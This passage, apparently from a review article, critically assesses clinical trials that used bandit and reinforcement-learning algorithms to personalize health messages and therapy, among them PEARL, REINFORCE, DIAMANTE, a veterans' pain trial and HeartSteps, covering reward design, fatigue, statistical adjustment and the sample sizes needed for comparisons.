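The PEARL trial doesn't quite support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that static rules can't adapt to changes in people's lives, because its static rules came from behavioral theory and a questionnaire, while the bandit learned from results. The most influential inputs to the bandit's model were the person's baseline steps, weight and age, which the model didn't update during the 60 days. These inputs may predict how much a person walks rather than which nudge suits her. Still, a rule learned once from PEARL's data and then frozen might do as well as a bandit that keeps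 learning, and it would be much easier to run.

### Why the advantage shrank

The bandit's lead over random nudges fell by about a third between the first month and the second. Lee and colleagues, who designed the largest trial, suggest that the reward was partly responsible, because it covered only the next 24 hours and gave the algorithm no credit for keeping people engaged longer. They recommend a reward that also counts long-term habits. The earlier examples of fatigue raise the same objection to bandits.

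The data give little support to the idea that the bandit group tired of the nudges. The team fitted a straight line to each group's daily steps. Without nudges, the daily count fell by 4.5 steps with each day of the trial. In the bandit group it fell 0.6 steps a day faster (95% confidence interval 3.4 faster to 2.2 slower). Most of the bandit group's decline therefore also occurred in people who had no nudges to tire of. Over 60 days, the bandit's lead over no nudges would have shrunk by 36 steps, but the data are also compatible with a decrease of about 200 or an increase of about 130.

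PEARL's design also limited the harm that a short-sighted algorithm could do. The algorithm could not choose to send nothing. Everyone in the three nudged groups got one message a day, so any fatigue from the number of messages should have affected the random group as well. Full reinforcement learning with the same 12 actions could not have skipped a day either.

If the bandit reduced its own advantage over time, repetition is a more likely cause. There were about 155 messages on six themes, or about 26 per theme. Over 60 days, the random group got about ten messages on each theme. If the bandit followed its model 70% of the time and always preferred the same theme for one person, that person would have received 45 messages on that theme, including many repeats. The model accounted for the past week's nudges, so it could have moved away from a theme that had stopped working, but it would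 not have saved a good theme for later.

The team could test this with data it already has. In the random group, how often a person had recently seen each theme depended only on chance. If a planning message worked less well after a week with several planning messages than after a week with none, that would be a delayed effect of the algorithm's choices. The 1,902 people analyzed in that group could supply about 114,000 nudges for the comparison, far more than the HeartSteps estimates of fatigue were based on.

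Daily nudges evidently did not drive people out of the study in large numbers. Such dropout is a common fear about notifications, but the group without nudges had the highest withdrawal rate, at 13.5%, compared with about 10.6% in the other three groups combined. Some people in that group may have left because they had expected messages and got none.

### Compared with no messages

REINFORCE, a trial at a Boston hospital, tested whether daily texts help people with type 2 diabetes take their pills (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*). The researchers randomly assigned 29 patients to texts chosen by a contextual bandit and 31 to no texts apart from technical reminders. For six months, all 60 used electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening.

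The bandit chose whether a text should include each of five features, such as a mention of loved ones or of how many days the patient had taken her pills that week. The reward was the share of the day's doses taken. As in PEARL, the bandit could not choose to send no text, and each text was credited only with the immediate response. The algorithm's inputs included the number of days since it last used each feature, so it could respond to repetition without planning for it.

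Patients who received texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% for those who did not. The difference of 6.6 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 8. After adjusting for differences between the groups in education, marital status and other characteristics, Lauffenburger and colleagues estimated a gain of 13.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. Adjustment is legitimate, particularly in a small trial, where chance can leave the groups unequal. But the result depends heavily on it here, because it doubled the estimated effect and made it narrowly significant.

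The trial was also much too small to reliably detect the planned difference of 10 points in adherence. The team had assumed a standard deviation of 12.5 points, but the actual figure was about 30. Because the required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation, the trial would have needed nearly six times as many patients.

The algorithm's predictions improved during the trial, and by the end the five features explained over 40% of the daily variation in adherence. Lauffenburger and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that the algorithm learned to send better texts, but it could have learned to predict which patients would take their pills without its texts affecting adherence.

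Such data can easily mislead, as the comparison of message types in REINFORCE shows. Adherence averaged 81% on days with a text about the dangers of missing pills and 76% on days with a text about the benefits of taking them, but the algorithm moved from the first kind to the second. It used warnings most in the early months, when the pill bottles were new and may themselves have prompted people to take their medicine. The averages therefore mix the effect of the text with the effect of time. No group received generic texts, so the trial can't show whether the learning helped.

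### Compared with other ways of choosing

The DIAMANTE trial, like PEARL, included a group that received randomly chosen messages. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) studied people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. A quarter of the participants preferred Spanish, and over a third came from public clinics in San Francisco. The pandemic disrupted recruitment, and the team analyzed 168 people instead of the planned 276.

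For one group, a bandit using Thompson sampling picked a message about the person's steps, a motivational message and a time to send them each day. It could leave out either message. Its target was the person's step count over the coming day. A second group got random choices from the same options, and a third got only a weekly question about mood.

The main result was that the bandit group's daily step count rose by 3.6 steps with each day of the trial, significantly faster than in either of the other groups. Over 24 weeks, that is a total increase of 606 steps, or 19%. The same model also gives each group's daily step count at the start and end of the trial.

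| Group | Steps at the start | Rise over 24 weeks | Steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

The bandit group began about 500 steps behind the random group and ended 46 steps ahead. Averaged over the whole trial, it walked less than the random group. The starting differences could easily be due to chance, and a group that starts low may have more room to improve. So the trial shows that the bandit group caught up, which is much weaker evidence of a benefit than a 19% gain suggests.

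The statistical model also made the trends look more certain than they were. It included a separate starting level for each person but only one trend for each group. People's trends surely differ, and with about 55 people in each group, a few steep trends could produce much of the gap. Among the people recruited online, who made up most of the sample, the bandit group's trend was not significantly steeper than the other groups'.

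The bandit also sent more messages, about 1.85 a day compared with 1.56 in the random group. It left out the message about steps 6% of the time and the motivational one 9% of the time, compared with 20% and 24% in the random group. Part of any benefit may therefore have come from sending more messages rather than choosing them better. Participants' own phones counted their steps, and the team gave no instructions about carrying the phones. More messages about steps might have led people to carry their phones more, which would raise the count without any extra walking.

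An algorithm rewarded only for the next day's steps should rarely skip a message, and this one rarely did. If the extra messages tired people, the effect was too weak to stop the group's steps from rising. But the team fitted a single straight line to all 24 weeks, which can't show a rise followed by a decline.

The trial with the most at stake for patients used an algorithm to allocate therapists' time. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) set out the plan for a study of cognitive behavioral therapy in US veterans with chronic pain. The results appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022, and Neuroscience News reprinted the abstract. All 278 patients had chronic back pain and were offered ten weeks of treatment by phone. In the standard group, a therapist called for 45 minutes every week. In the other group,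 patients reported how they were doing in short automated calls each day, and an algorithm used the reports to recommend each week's treatment, which was a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist.

The team tested whether the algorithm-guided treatment, which used less than half as much of the therapists' time, was at least nearly as good as the standard one, and it was. After three months, patients in the algorithm's group scored 0.72 points lower on a 24-point disability scale, where lower is better. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.06 points lower to 0.62 higher, so any disadvantage was small. After six months, 37% of the algorithm's group had improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 19% of the standard group. In the algorithm's group, 82% of patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% in the standard group.

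Of these results, this one has the most obvious practical value, since therapists are scarce. But the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the learning algorithm. Shorter, more flexible sessions may have kept people in treatment regardless of how they were chosen, and a simple rule, such as giving a full call to anyone whose pain had worsened, might have worked as well. The abstract describes the algorithm only as reinforcement learning, which can mean either a bandit or a method that plans ahead, so the trial can't count as evidence for bandits in particular.

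### Trials without health results

Much of what researchers know about running bandits in health apps comes from Oralytics, MiWaves and HeartSteps, but no published result appears to show whether the learning algorithms in these apps improved users' health.

Recent papers have used the Oralytics data to study when people brush, which helps designers decide when to send a prompt. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) analyzed brushing times from 68 participants, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) tested ways of adapting the timing to each person. The second paper excluded ten participants because faulty synchronization had delivered messages outside their 70 days in the trial.

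Research on smart toothbrushes does not fill the gap. The review *Smart Toothbrushes and AI-Assisted Oral Hygiene Monitoring* found that most trials lasted 12 weeks or less. It also concluded that researchers can't separate the effect of adaptive AI from the effects of the sensors, apps and messages that come with it.

MiWaves was a pilot without a control group. *It felt more real* examines what it was like to use and reports that participants generally liked the timing and frequency of the messages. That is encouraging for a program that has to keep young people's attention, but it does not show whether they used less cannabis.

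For HeartSteps V2, Liao and colleagues report only the early figures from eight pilot participants, described above. PEARL's group without nudges shows why such before-and-after figures are unreliable. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from a year-long HeartSteps trial in Southern California, but it models ten participants chosen for having enough data, so its results can't be used to estimate a benefit. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, the HeartSteps team is using the V2 data to build simulators for the next version.

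These teams have mostly treated their trials as steps in developing an app, so the lack of health results doesn't mean that the apps failed. The strongest part of their record is smooth operation, and they don't yet have comparable evidence of benefit. Gazi and colleagues cite Oralytics and MiWaves, along with PEARL, REINFORCE and DIAMANTE, as trials in which reinforcement learning has shown promise, though for Oralytics and MiWaves that promise concerns feasibility.

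### Bandits against full reinforcement learning

None of these trials compared a bandit with full reinforcement learning, and no published trial appears to have tested both on people while the algorithms were still learning. The smoking experiment described earlier came closest, but its policies were fixed before the comparison began and its result was inconclusive.

The forthcoming ADAPT trial won't settle the matter either, because it has no group with a bandit. Liu and colleagues plan to enroll 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients and randomly assign half to activity suggestions from an algorithm that plans ahead. The other half won't have the algorithm. The researchers will separately randomize who gets a second intervention, aimed at motivation. The trial could show that a program with a planning algorithm works, which is what REINFORCE tried to show for a bandit.

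A direct comparison would have to be large, because the difference between two learning algorithms is likely to be smaller than the difference between learning and chance. Suppose full reinforcement learning would add 50 steps a day to what a bandit achieves, about a third of the bandit's lead over random nudges in PEARL's second month. If the change in a person's daily steps has a standard deviation of 1,700, which fits PEARL's figures at a correlation of 0.6, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

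2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1,700² / 50² ≈ 18,000 people per group

with usable data. At PEARL's rate of exclusions, the team would have to enroll about 32,000 people in each group. A company with millions of users could do this, but a university team could not.

Unlike PEARL, the app would also need the option to send nothing.
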